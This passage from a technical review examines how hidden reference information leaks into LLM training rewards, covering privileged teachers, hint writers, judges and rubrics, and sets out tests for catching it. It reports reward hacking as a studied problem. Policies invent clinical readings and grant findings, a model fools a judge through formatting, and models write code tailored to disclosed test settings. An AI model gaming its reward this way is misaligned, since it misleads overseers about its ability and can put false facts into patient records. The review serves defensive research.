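If a full solution makes the teacher's advice hard to follow, a vaguer hint might work better. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students of three sizes with five kinds of teacher context. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, using each student's best checkpoint for each competition.

| What the teacher read | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
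|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full worked solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Name of a suitable strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| General way to frame the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category of problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The smallest student did best with the full solution, and the larger two did slightly better with hints. Most differences are small, and the table comes from single training runs. However, repeated runs also favoured framing and category hints over full solutions for the larger students. Naming the category, in about 18 tokens, worked roughly as well as a 657-token solution.

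One explanation is that much of the benefit has nothing to do with the answer. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, included teachers that had no reference at all, or the answer to a different problem. After 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter student had improved by:

| What the teacher read | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
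| No reference | 1.8 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 |
| Correct final answer | 2.4 |
| Polished solution | 3.1 |
| Complete reasoning trace | 2.4 |

The teacher reasoned at length before answering, while the student answered directly during training, so the teacher could pass on some of its reasoning habits even without a reference. The polished solution's extra 1.3 points were not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of reference. In a second model family, complete traces added 2 points at step 50. When the students reasoned at length during training instead, the same references produced losses rather than gains in both families.

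These results suggest that a developer worried about hidden facts should first try a teacher without *z*. On these mathematics problems, that would have kept more than half of the benefit.

Robert and Qader propose a rule, borrowed from robotics, that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the information available in real use. This rule closely resembles the condition for an answer key. They rank the bare final answer as the riskiest context and error feedback among the safest, but warn that the evidence for the ranking is incomplete. Tian and colleagues' results support the ranking only weakly, since larger students did about as well with the bare answer as with the full solution.

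In one comparison from the review, a critic model copied the correct steps of the student's reasoning word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. A student whose teacher read this critique scored 5.3 points higher than one whose teacher read the reference solution. The critique changes the teacher's advice mainly where the student went wrong, which is ideal for a mathematics problem. It could be harmful for a clinic note, because a critic working from the doctor's note might correct only the missing blood pressure and so concentrate the whole signal on that hidden fact.

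### Following the teacher only part of the way

In Yang and colleagues' remedy, the correctness of the final answer determines whether training reinforces or discourages an attempt, and the teacher only adjusts how much credit each word gets. They limit this adjustment to 10% at the start and reduce it to zero by step 50. The model averaged 56.2%, 2.3 points above GRPO.

Their claim that this design makes leakage impossible seems too strong. Within a successful attempt, words that the hidden answer favours still get slightly more credit. And if the reward itself depends on a hidden fact, training already pushes the model in the wrong direction.

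Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, instead measure how much teacher and student disagree at each word. The training target is a blend of the two:

$$\text{target}(a)\;\propto\;q(a\mid h,z)^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi(a\mid h)^{\,\alpha}.$$

The weight α is zero when the teacher and student agree and grows with their disagreement, up to a fixed limit. If the teacher gives a word a 90% probability, the student gives it 20%, and α is 0.5, the target is 60%. On science questions, the method beat GRPO and SDPO by up to 4.2% in accuracy over 16 attempts.

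This should weaken the push towards an unspoken blood pressure reading, where the teacher would be much more certain than the student. However, the teacher and student also disagree when the student has made an ordinary mistake. The method cannot distinguish a hidden fact from a useful correction, so it weakens the push towards both.

### Checking a hint before using it

A hint writer that earns reward when another model solves the problem can do so simply by putting the answer in the hint. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, trained a model to rewrite questions so that other, fixed models could solve them more easily. The rewriter doesn't receive the answer, but it can solve the problem itself and include its solution in the rewritten question.

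To catch this, a separate model measures the perplexity of the correct answer, which is low when the answer is easy to predict. It does so once after the original question and once after the rewritten one. The rewriter loses reward if

$$\frac{\text{perplexity of the answer after the original question}}{\text{perplexity of the answer after the rewritten question}}>\tau.$$

If the rewriting lowers the perplexity from 12 to 2, for example, the ratio is 6. Without this penalty, accuracy on validation questions rose quickly and later declined. Removing it lowered scores by 2.2 points on one mathematics test for the smallest solver and by 1.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

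The check takes little compute, but good hints also make the right answer easier to predict, so the threshold τ has to separate an ordinary improvement from a suspicious jump. A rewriter can still leak answer information undetected if the jump stays below τ.

Another option is to ask a separate model whether the hint gives the answer away. Tian and colleagues instructed their hint writers never to include the final answer, and a text search found no copies of it. A model-assisted audit of 1,200 problems still found hints that gave the answer in other words. With a large hint writer, this happened in 1.42% of strategy hints, 0.33% of framing hints and 0.08% of category hints. With an 8-billion-parameter writer, the rates were 4.17%, 2.58% and 0.17%.

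Success with a different solver does not replace these checks, because a hint containing the answer would help any solver. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter hint writer when a fixed 32-billion-parameter model solved the problem. The share of hard problems solved within 128 attempts rose from 19.0% to 39.2%, and the hints also helped a 70-billion-parameter model from another family.

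Both checks look for the final answer. In a clinical task where the answer is the diagnosis, a hint such as "remember the raised blood pressure" could pass both, even though the student cannot know the patient's blood pressure.

### Why developers still use informed teachers

The main attraction is faster learning from the same problems. According to Robert and Qader, the original OPSD experiments used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD matched or exceeded GRPO on mathematics. The saving in computation is proportionally smaller than the saving in tokens, because at an equal token budget an OPSD step on an 8-billion-parameter model took 20.6 seconds, compared with 11.2 for GRPO.

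An informed teacher can also help when every attempt in a GRPO group fails. All the advantages are then zero, so GRPO provides no learning signal. A teacher with a hint may solve the same problem and give the student something to learn from.

The strongest results come from the agents in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. With 45 training tasks in travel planning, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 27.5% on new tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning and 44.1% with the best version that used hints. On customer service tasks for an online shop, the figures were 23.9% and 31.1%. The hints recorded which tools a successful agent had used, and the student could call the same tools. A model writing a clinic note has no such tool for finding a reading that nobody spoke aloud.

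## How to test a reward for leakage

A developer can run most tests for answer leakage before training starts, using outputs sampled from the untrained policy. Rescoring a few hundred clinic notes costs far less than a training run, so those tests come first. None of the clinical, review or contract projects described so far ran the full sequence of tests, and much of the evidence comes from related problems.

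### Trace each field to its source and time

The developer lists every field in the judge's prompt or the reward model's input and records who produced it, when, and whether the policy will have it in real use. A field fails if the policy won't have it. For a judge of clinic notes, the transcript passes, but the doctor's filed note and any rubric drawn from it fail, because the note may include measurements the doctor never said aloud. A field that fails may still work as an answer key, so the developer runs the other tests on it.

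A field of unknown origin should also fail, as it does in the checker that Bao and colleagues built for hospital data.

The developer should also trace the data used to build the judge, since test answers can leak in there. *SeekJudge* guards against leakage in its training examples, prompt search and score fitting. Its training tasks share no goal with any test. Its developers fitted a small model, which turns seven scores into one verdict, on the same three benchmarks for which they report results. To measure the effect of this overlap, they refitted the model so that it never scored an attempt used to fit it. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, went from 76.6, 74.2 and 85.1 to 75.9, 75.8 and 84.6, so the overlap had hardly inflated them.

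### Score again with the field removed

*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) describes a leakage check for safety audits in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour, such as flattery, from another. The audit's prompts contain the name of the behaviour, an identifier for the scenario and the auditor's instructions. A judge that reads these may give a high score because the conversation is about flattery, even if the model under test never flattered anyone. The check is to rescore a sample of conversations with this metadata deleted or replaced by neutral placeholders. A large difference between the original and new scores means the judge is relying on the metadata. *Value Probes* gives no results for the check and no threshold for a large difference.

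The same check works for a judge of clinic notes. In this example, with invented numbers, nobody in the transcript mentions a blood pressure reading, but the doctor's note records a raised one. The judge scores four notes with the doctor's note in its prompt, and again without it.

| Policy's note | Score with doctor's note | Advantage | Score without it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete, no reading | 7 | +1 | 9 | +3 |
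| B: omits the follow-up date, no reading | 5 | −1 | 7 | +1 |
| C: complete, invents a raised reading | 9 | +3 | 4 | −2 |
| D: complete, invents a normal reading | 3 | −3 | 4 | −2 |

The average score is 6 both times, so comparing averages would not reveal that note C falls from first place to joint last. With the doctor's note in the prompt, GRPO would reinforce an invented reading.

The developer should also score the same notes twice with the same prompt to measure how much the judge's scores vary by chance. A shift larger than this variation is a reason to read the notes, but it does not prove a leak. The ranking would also change if the doctor's note had helped the judge notice that a draft left out an allergy the patient mentioned. The test can also miss a fact that appears in two fields, since deleting the doctor's note has little effect if the rubric still gives points for a raised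 reading.

### Score the metadata without the output

Jao and Lampinen's next check is to give the judge the scenario with the tested model's replies removed. Scores should then be at their minimum. For clinic notes, the judge would receive the transcript, the doctor's note, the rubric and an empty draft. If the empty draft earns points, the judge is crediting content from elsewhere in the prompt.

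The equivalent test for a reward model is to predict the labels from the other fields alone. Jao and Lampinen do this for their probes, simple models that predict a judge's scores from the tested model's internal activations. A probe that reads only activations from before the first reply should do no better than chance. They also retrain probes with the labels shuffled across scenarios and distrust any that still score well.

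This test can't detect the leak in the invented example. An empty draft contains no reading to match, so it would score zero even though note C earned the top score.

### Swap in another case's reference

The judge now scores the same drafts against the filed note of another patient, whose visit had a similar transcript but a different blood pressure. If the higher scores shift to the drafts that match the new reading, the reward depends on a fact that is missing from the policy's input.

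An unchanged ranking does not show that the reward is free of leakage, because judges sometimes ignore a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and measured how accurately thirteen judges graded against the new reference. With random replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by rejecting every answer, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

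GPT-4o still scored 77.1% when the replacements were plausible, so the swapped reference should come from a similar case. A judge will probably follow the reference on one patient's blood pressure, because it has no prior knowledge of it, but may not follow the reference on general medical facts.

### Count the points that the input cannot support

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates rubrics, gives a usable rule for single criteria. If a criterion requires a specific number, name, date or quotation, that content must be in the prompt, follow from it by ordinary reasoning, or be common knowledge. Otherwise the rubric writer must drop the criterion or reword it so that the correct behaviour passes. For example, "records the blood pressure" could become "records the blood pressure if the conversation gives one".

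Adding up the weights of the criteria that fail gives the share of the reward at risk:

$$U=\frac{\text{points for criteria that }x\text{ cannot support}}{\text{all positive points}}$$

A 20-point rubric with 5 points for an unspoken reading has a *U* of 25%. Any value above zero needs a closer look, because even a few points can determine which of several similar notes ranks first.

A model can do a first pass over the rubric. *PaperGym* (2026) gives a model a research question and its rubric, and asks whether each criterion can be inferred directly from the question. The paper calls the inferable criteria "leakage", because its aim is rubrics that the question does not give away. For answer leakage, the criteria to check are instead the ones that cannot be inferred from the question. Many of these will be fair, since a good answer often needs expertise that the question does not spell out.

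Asking a model more generally what is wrong with a rubric works poorly. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) damaged 60 expert rubrics in eight known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. The model was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as undamaged. It missed all 60 cases of what they call ungrounded verification, probably the category closest to unsupported criteria. An expert who has only *x* should therefore review the model's list.

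### Why the training judge cannot check itself

Once training starts, the developer needs a measurement that does not use the same hidden information. Suppose the reward is the sum of *S*, the credit for the ability wanted, and *L*, the credit for matching hidden facts. A test with the same judge and the same kind of reference reports

$$\Delta R=\Delta S+\Delta L.$$

If training lowers *S* by 0.05 and raises *L* by 0.15, the test shows a gain of 0.10 even though *S* fell. Testing on new patients does not solve this, because a model that has learned to invent likely readings will do the same for them and earn the same credit.

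*SeekJudge* scored every attempt during training with both the judge that supplied the reward and the benchmark's own rules, and it shows how far the two results can diverge. The table gives the percentage-point rise in each pass rate over 75 training steps for three judges.

| Judge supplying the reward | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 |
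| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 |

A developer relying on CUAJudge's verdicts would have reported six times the improvement measured by the rules. Some of the difference may come from errors in the rules. When a person rechecked 71 attempts on which the rules and another judge disagreed, that judge was right on 48.

### Compare with a stronger judge that has only the input

A stronger judge can find the training judge's mistakes, but only if whatever caused them does not also affect the stronger judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three frontier models graded answers against the training rubric. When GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, supplied the reward on medical questions, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

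These models had the same rubric as the training judge, so they could not reveal flaws in the rubric itself. The researchers therefore had the same three models compare the trained and untrained models' answers with and without the rubric. For the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it.

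A leaking reference would escape notice in the same way. A stronger judge with access to the doctor's note might even reward invented details more reliably than a weak judge when they match the note. The stronger judge should instead receive only *x*, the output and general instructions. A gain that appears under the training judge but not under this restricted judge suggests a leak or a judging fault. The restricted judge will miss some errors that a good reference would expose, so an expert should read a sample of the cases where the two judges disagree.

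The same paper describes a signal that needs no judge. It samples answers from the policy with the rubric in the prompt, then measures how much less likely those answers become without the rubric. The three models' scores rose as this gap closed, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. This signal would not help detect leakage, though, because a policy that learned to guess what a leaking rubric rewards would also close the gap.

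### Count unsupported statements during training

At regular checkpoints, a fixed checker splits a sample of outputs into claims and marks those that *x* does not support. If the reward and the number of unsupported claims rise together, the developer should stop and investigate. Both the number per note and the percentage matter, because a longer note can contain more unsupported claims at the same percentage. In the rubric experiments above, answers became much longer during training and contained more incorrect claims.

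The developer can also check how often the invented readings match the hidden record. The policy has no access to that record on a new case, so the invented readings should match it no more often than they match the record of another patient with an equivalent transcript. A higher match rate on training cases suggests memorization. If the rate is also higher on new cases, hidden information has probably reached the policy's input.

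This test works only for statements of fact. It would not detect a contract policy that learned to open by proposing the figure the parties later signed, because a proposal is not a claim that the draft could support or contradict.

### Test on new cases with deployment inputs

For the last test, the developer assembles each input exactly as in real use. Someone who has read only *x* writes any questions the test needs, and the scoring uses neither the training judge nor its rubric. If the policy does much worse here than on the training reward's own test, it has learned something from the reward that does not help in real use.

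*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) shows the value of running such a test both with and without the disclosed information. Models searched for faster versions of cryptographic code, and some task descriptions disclosed the settings of the final test. Some models then wrote code specifically for those settings. Removing the disclosure eliminated all four shortcuts that relied on it. In one case, the speed of GPT-5.5's code in the final test fell from 2.31 times the baseline to 0.68 times. Another shortcut survived because the model could guess the setting from public standards, so removing a field does not help if the policy can predict its contents.

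New cases from the same generator may be too similar to the training cases to reveal a problem. Jao and Lampinen used four methods to make training examples for an earlier kind of probe. Probes trained on examples from two of the methods scored 0.94 on test examples made the same way, but averaged only 0.51 and 0.43 on examples made the other ways (0.5 is chance).

### What audits before training can predict

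No one has measured how well these tests predict the harm from answer leakage. Two experiments on other reward faults suggest that an audit that uses few resources can at least locate the problem.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Each problem had about three original tests and about a hundred newer ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the newer ones. Zhang then trained the model with the original tests as the reward.

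A problem's audit score predicted how much of its reward went to programs that failed the newer tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Such programs made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on problems the audit had flagged, and 2.1% on the rest. A full review found that 48% of these programs were wrong. Most of the others failed because of defects in the newer tests.

But the faulty reward did little measurable damage. A model trained with the newer tests did only 0.20 percentage points better on held-out problems than one trained with the faulty reward. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training did not make them more common. The audit therefore predicted where the reward would go wrong but not how much harm it would do. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, and longer training could give different results.

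Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first. They used 14 kinds of empty answer to mathematics problems, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. For each, they measured how often the judge accepted it and how often the starting policy wrote it. With *N* outputs per training step, the product is the expected number of rewarded exploits:

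$$\text{exposure}=N\times P(\text{policy writes it})\times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

In their set-up, *N* was 256. A pattern that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that the policy writes only 0.3% of the time but the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. In all 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit the judge, the pattern with the highest exposure took over first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in only 6 of those runs.

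The starting policy almost never wrote these answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues had added them to its earlier training. Without that addition, the policy did not exploit the reward within 300 steps. For answer leakage, a developer could count how often the untrained policy invents a reading and measure how much extra credit the judge gives when the reading matches. A common invention that earns a little extra credit may be more urgent than a rare one that earns a lot.

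### Telling leakage from bad judging

In those two experiments, the tests and judges accepted wrong answers, a judging error that can happen without any hidden fact reaching the reward. A case on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, shows how similar judging errors and leakage can look from the outside.

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards. For the reward in one of the 16 runs, GPT-4o compared Qwen3-4B's answers with the correct answers. After about 400 steps, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, as judged by GPT-4o, had risen from about 5% to about 95%. SimpleQA was not in the training data, but the evaluation used the same judge as the reward.

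Su then checked whether each answer contained the correct one. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the correct answer or its main words. Of the accepted answers, 85% contained neither. The post's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, which the post's table contradicts. Su does not explain why the judged accuracy is so far below 95% in this sample.

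The model had learned to write headings, bullet points and sections titled "Key context". Five repeated gradings gave almost the same result, so chance was not the cause. When GPT-4o rewrote other models' answers in a similar format, their scores rose by 7 to 13 points, although it was meant to leave the content unchanged. When GPT-5 did the rewriting, scores rose by up to 17 points, but some of that increase could be because GPT-5 also corrected answers.

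Most of the rewarded outputs here did not match the reference at all, whereas answer leakage would make them match it suspiciously well. The table shows how the tests should distinguish the two faults. Su ran only the reference search and the reformatting test, so the other entries are expected results.

| Test | Answer leakage | Judge fooled by format |
|---|---|---|
| Search rewarded outputs for the reference's content | Present, but *x* does not support it | Mostly absent |
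| Remove the reference | Credit for the hidden fact disappears | The favoured format still wins |
| Swap in a similar case's reference | Credit moves to outputs that match it | The favoured format still wins |
| Change the format but not the content | Little change | Scores change |
| Use a stronger judge with the same reference | It probably agrees | It probably disagrees |
| Use a stronger judge with only *x* | It disagrees | It probably disagrees |

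The last test detects both faults but doesn't show which one is present, so a developer who finds a disagreement should go back to the removal and swap tests. The two faults also need different remedies. Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that still contained the correct answer, and saw no further exploitation in later runs. If the reference leaks, a clearer prompt like this could make the problem worse, because the judge would follow the hidden facts more closely.

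## Rules for deciding what the judge may see

The simplest rule against answer leakage is to score only inputs available at deployment. This rule can be read in three ways, and a reward can satisfy one reading while violating another.

### Three readings of the rule

| Reading | Requirement | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted policy | The policy receives only *x* | Dependence on a field that will be missing in real use | Very little |
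| Supported credit | The reward credits a statement only if *x* supports it | Rewards for guessing and invention | Somebody has to check every criterion, and some true information goes unused |
| Restricted judge | The judge receives only *x* and *y* | Any effect of hidden facts in the judge's prompt | Less accurate verdicts when the judge cannot do the task itself |

The reward can still leak answer information when the policy's input is restricted. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the policy sees only a question, while the judge also sees a source passage and a rubric. The passage works as an answer key if a well-trained model could have learned its contents. If the passage is the only record of some fact, the policy can earn credit for that fact only by guessing. The reward also rose on held-out examples, but the judge had the same kinds of information there, so the rise does not show whether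 the policy had learned the facts or was guessing.

A judge that sees limited information can still reward made-up content. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a text comes from a set of real examples rather than the policy. That probability was the policy's only reward. In one experiment, the policy was given the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health and wrote the abstract. The reward model saw only the title and the abstract when scoring.

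As training went on, the abstracts began to include "purported preliminary findings", which nobody could know from a title. Biomedical researchers who compared each generated abstract with the real one mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. The reward model had presumably learned from real abstracts that a convincing proposal reports findings. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the reward model, which would make those results part of *x*.

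Developers need a restricted judge when the same judge will run in the finished product, for example to pick the best of several drafts, because no reference answer will be available there. They also need one when the judge is not permitted to read the material. In their study of private documents, Chen and colleagues treated every model trained with the documents as a violation, even if its behaviour showed no sign of them.

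In other cases, the restriction may reduce accuracy, since a weak judge without a reference accepts many wrong answers. But sometimes there is no loss. On short factual questions, Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the majority answer among samples it produced before training. With no labels and no judge, the model earned as much reward as one trained with the answer key, and it kept answering the questions about former capitals that it had learned to refuse when trained with a strict judge. Clinic notes and letters would need a different method, because long documents rarely match word for word.

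### A procedure for each fact

Most developers can let the judge see more than *x* if they check each fact that it would use.

1. Is the fact in *x*? If so, every participant may have it.
2. If it is not, could a competent person work it out or fairly predict it from *x*? If so, the judge may use it as an answer key. The judge should return only a score, because a written comment could reveal the fact to the policy.
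3. If not, the developer removes the fact from the reference answers and criteria, or credits the output for saying that the information is missing.

These questions apply to single facts because one document often mixes facts that need different treatment.

To answer the second question, the developer can ask two experts to do the task with only *x*. If careful people often disagree, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends rewriting the prompt, adding context or splitting the task. Adding context is often the best fix, but only if the product can supply it in real use.

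Agreement between experts is not enough, because two doctors asked to guess a blood pressure that was never spoken might both say "raised". Each expert should also say whether they would put the answer in a real document. A prediction is fair if they would, or if the output can state a probability and the reward scores that probability properly.

The fact must also be the right content for this output. The signed liability limit in the contract example fails this test, no matter how predictable it is.

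### A referral letter

Suppose a 58-year-old smoker tells his family doctor that he has been hoarse for six weeks. The doctor feels his neck, says aloud that she finds no lumps, and refers him to an ear, nose and throat clinic. She also weighs him and sees that he has lost 5 kg, but doesn't mention it. In real use, the model will draft the referral letter from the transcript, the medication list in the patient's record and the clinic's referral form.

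The doctor's own letter reports the hoarseness, asks for an urgent appointment and mentions the weight loss. The hoarseness is in *x*. Nobody mentions urgency in the consultation, but a competent doctor could infer it from the symptoms and the criteria on the form, so it can serve as an answer key. The developer deletes the weight loss from the reference because nobody could infer it.

| Field | Policy | Judge | Rubric writer | Evaluator |
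|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, medication list, referral form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor's letter without the unsupported facts | No | Yes, as an answer key | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor's original letter | No | No | No | Only to count lucky matches |
| Clinic's later diagnosis | No | No | No | Only to study outcomes |
| Policy's reasoning | Writes it | No | No | Yes |
| Training rubric | No | Yes | Writes it | No, uses a separate one |

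A person or a model has to compare the doctor's letter with *x* to produce the cleaned version. If a model does this, people should check a sample, since GPT-4 missed many mentions of earlier exams in Banerjee and colleagues' radiology reports. If training uses a critic, the critic may also read the cleaned letter and the rubric. *Le Critique* also allows the critic to read the other outputs for the same prompt and their rewards.

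The clinic's form includes a question about weight, so the rubric still needs a criterion for it. In this invented example, a letter can earn 4 points for the history, 3 for the right urgency and 3 for weight. Under the original weight criterion, a letter earns the 3 points for reporting weight loss. Under the revised one, it earns them for saying that the consultation did not cover weight, earns nothing if it doesn't mention weight, and loses 3 points if it reports weight loss. All three letters have a complete history.

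| Letter | Urgency | Weight | Original score (advantage) | Revised score (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urgent | Says that the consultation did not cover it | 7 (0) | 10 (+4) |
| B | Routine | Invents a loss | 7 (0) | 1 (−5) |
| C | Urgent | Does not mention it | 7 (0) | 7 (+1) |

Under the original criterion, letter B's invented detail happens to be correct and makes up for its wrong urgency, so all three letters get the same score and the group gives GRPO no signal. The revised criterion gives them different scores. Letter A is also the most useful, because it prompts the doctor to add the weight before she sends it.

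### Enforcing the permissions in software

The permissions work only if the training software enforces them. With OpenAI's graders, a text template passes on only the fields the developer names, but a grader written in Python receives the whole training row, including any reference answer.

The documentation's example judge prompt contains the reference and the model's answer, but not the question. Such a judge can only reward resemblance to the reference. If the reference were the doctor's original letter, the judge would favour drafts containing an invented weight loss.

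OpenAI is retiring these graders. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the Evals platform and the graders documented for it were due to shut down on November 30, 2026, and remaining customers cannot create new fine-tuning jobs starting January 6, 2027.

Open-source training libraries pass reference fields to the reward code. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* specifies that a custom reward function receives the prompts, the outputs and every other column in the dataset. verl's *Implment Reward Function for Dataset* describes reward code that receives the correct answer and the dataset's name along with each response.

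A reward function can safely receive a column that it ignores. But if it pastes everything it receives into the judge's prompt, the judge will see the doctor's original letter, and even a dataset name such as "urgent referrals" could reveal an answer. A safer design lists the permitted fields and excludes everything else by default.

### Keeping hidden facts out of the rubric

Rubricon, by Tkachenko and colleagues, has the clearest published filter for hidden facts, a rule against criteria that demand unsupported details. However, the filter covers only part of the process.

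Rubricon first writes five draft rubrics and picks the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for flaws and omissions that the rubric would miss, and turns them into new criteria. The filter is in the instructions for this later step but not in those for the first drafts. While writing those drafts, the rubric writer may read an expert's answer or reasoning, although its instructions describe these as only one example of good work.

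A later pruning step would not reliably catch a hidden fact either. It compares how often the two models' answers meet each criterion *c*:

$$e(c)=\text{strong model's pass rate}-\text{weak model's pass rate}$$

Rubricon removes a criterion if *e*(*c*) is below −0.10. If neither model ever guesses the hidden fact, both pass rates are zero, so *e*(*c*) is zero and the criterion stays.

The pruning step can also work against honest answers. It removes criteria that reward replying "data unavailable" rather than making a reasonable assumption. Removing them makes sense for a financial estimate but not for a referral letter, where an assumed value for the patient's weight could mislead the clinic.

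In one published example, a user asks what to do for a friend with a severe reaction to peanuts. Pruning the rubric removed seven criteria, including one against inventing the friend's medical history. Agreement with a physician's rubric on eight answers then rose from 0.42 to 0.93, so the pruned rubric was better for ranking those answers. The deleted criterion could still matter in training, because although it has no effect while every answer meets it, it would penalize the policy for starting to invent medical histories.

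Tkachenko and colleagues also tried comparing answers with an expert's reference and turning the differences into criteria. They dropped this step because the criteria tended to treat the expert's particular details and choices as requirements. This finding is qualitative, but it supports keeping full reference answers away from the rubric writer.

On 500 held-out medical questions with physicians' rubrics, a model trained on Rubricon's rubrics also scored 4.5% higher than one trained on the strongest rival's rubrics. The researchers tested each stage of the process but did not test the filter separately, so its contribution is unknown.

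Another safeguard is to separate the grader from the rubric writer. Rubricon's grader receives only the answer and one criterion, so it cannot give credit for something it read in a reference. It also cannot check the answer against the prompt, so a criterion such as "states the weight if the consultation gives one" would be useless without the transcript. The rubric writer has to resolve the condition first and write a criterion such as "does not state a weight loss".

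### Hiding the policy's reasoning

Developers may also hide part of the policy's output, such as its reasoning, because a judge that reads the reasoning may reward a persuasive argument instead of a good answer.

Bou and colleagues had a further reason to hide the policy's reasoning from the reward model. Their real examples contained no reasoning, so the reward model could have used its presence to identify the policy's outputs immediately. They therefore gave the reward model only the task and the final answer. They gave outputs in the wrong format no reward and excluded them from the reward model's training data, in case they contained stray reasoning.

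On tasks whose answers the policy could work out, this reward matched an exact check. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, the policy solved 94.9% of four-digit multiplications, compared with 93.8% when a program checked the answers. The reward model had learned from correct answers during its own training but did not receive them when scoring. With the same method, the policy invented findings in the grant abstracts, where the title did not contain the necessary information.

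Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SLCA-GRPO*, trained agents that call software tools and then summarize the results for a user. The judge of the summary receives the user's question, the tools' results and the summary, so it can check the summary against the same results that the agent had. It does not receive the agent's reasoning or tool calls. The researchers chose this arrangement partly to limit the influence of style. A separate program compares the tool calls with an answer key that lists the correct ones.

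Hiding the reasoning from the judge also removes the judge's control over it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes how the reasoning's length drifted because the judge never saw it. The developers added a length penalty that applied only above a generous limit, so that the policy had no incentive to aim for a particular length.

### Credit for saying that information is missing

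A reward for admitting that information is missing needs a matching penalty for claiming that it is missing when it is not. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) rewards the policy for declining to answer when a question lacks necessary details. When the question is complete, it rewards the correct answer and penalizes declining.

The reward depends on a label that shows whether each question is complete. The policy never sees this label, but it can work out from the question whether anything is missing, so the label is a legitimate answer key. The judge reads only the last two paragraphs of the final answer. This works for a short decision, but in a referral letter the judge would miss a made-up weight in the opening paragraph.

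If every "not recorded" entry in a referral letter earned a point, the policy would fill the letter with them. The rubric can prevent this by giving credit only when the missing item is on the clinic's form.

### Splitting the data by time and by case

A split by time keeps later information and memorized cases out of the test. It cuts off each input when the output is due and tests the policy on cases later than those in training. Bou and colleagues used abstracts of grants funded in fiscal year 2026 to reduce the chance that their starting models had already been trained on them.

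Splitting the data by case keeps everything about one patient, paper or negotiation in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the policy could memorize the 5 kg from one of the patient's consultations and reproduce it when tested on another. Zhan and colleagues set their test conversations aside before they cut the training conversations into single steps, so steps from one conversation could not end up in both sets.

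### Which rules experiments support

| Rule | Closest evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Give the policy only *x* | Removing disclosed test settings stopped four shortcuts in cryptographic code | Direct |
| Credit only what *x* supports | Unsupported claims fell when Jhaveri and colleagues used a source-grounded reward, but they did not test a leaking reward | Mostly argument |
| Give the judge only *x* and *y* | Some such judges match an answer key, and others accept most wrong answers | Mixed |
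| Return only a score | Some models taught word by word by a better-informed teacher cited solutions they had never seen | Indirect |
| Trace each criterion to the prompt | Tkachenko and colleagues tested their whole process but not this filter | Argument |
| Separate the grader from the rubric writer | No comparison with a combined design | Argument |
| Hide the policy's reasoning | Two systems trained well this way, without a comparison | Argument |
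| Credit saying that information is missing | Such rewards reduced wrong answers to factual questions | Direct for short answers |
| Split by case | Models memorized a grader's arbitrary verdicts on training questions, with no benefit on new ones | Direct |

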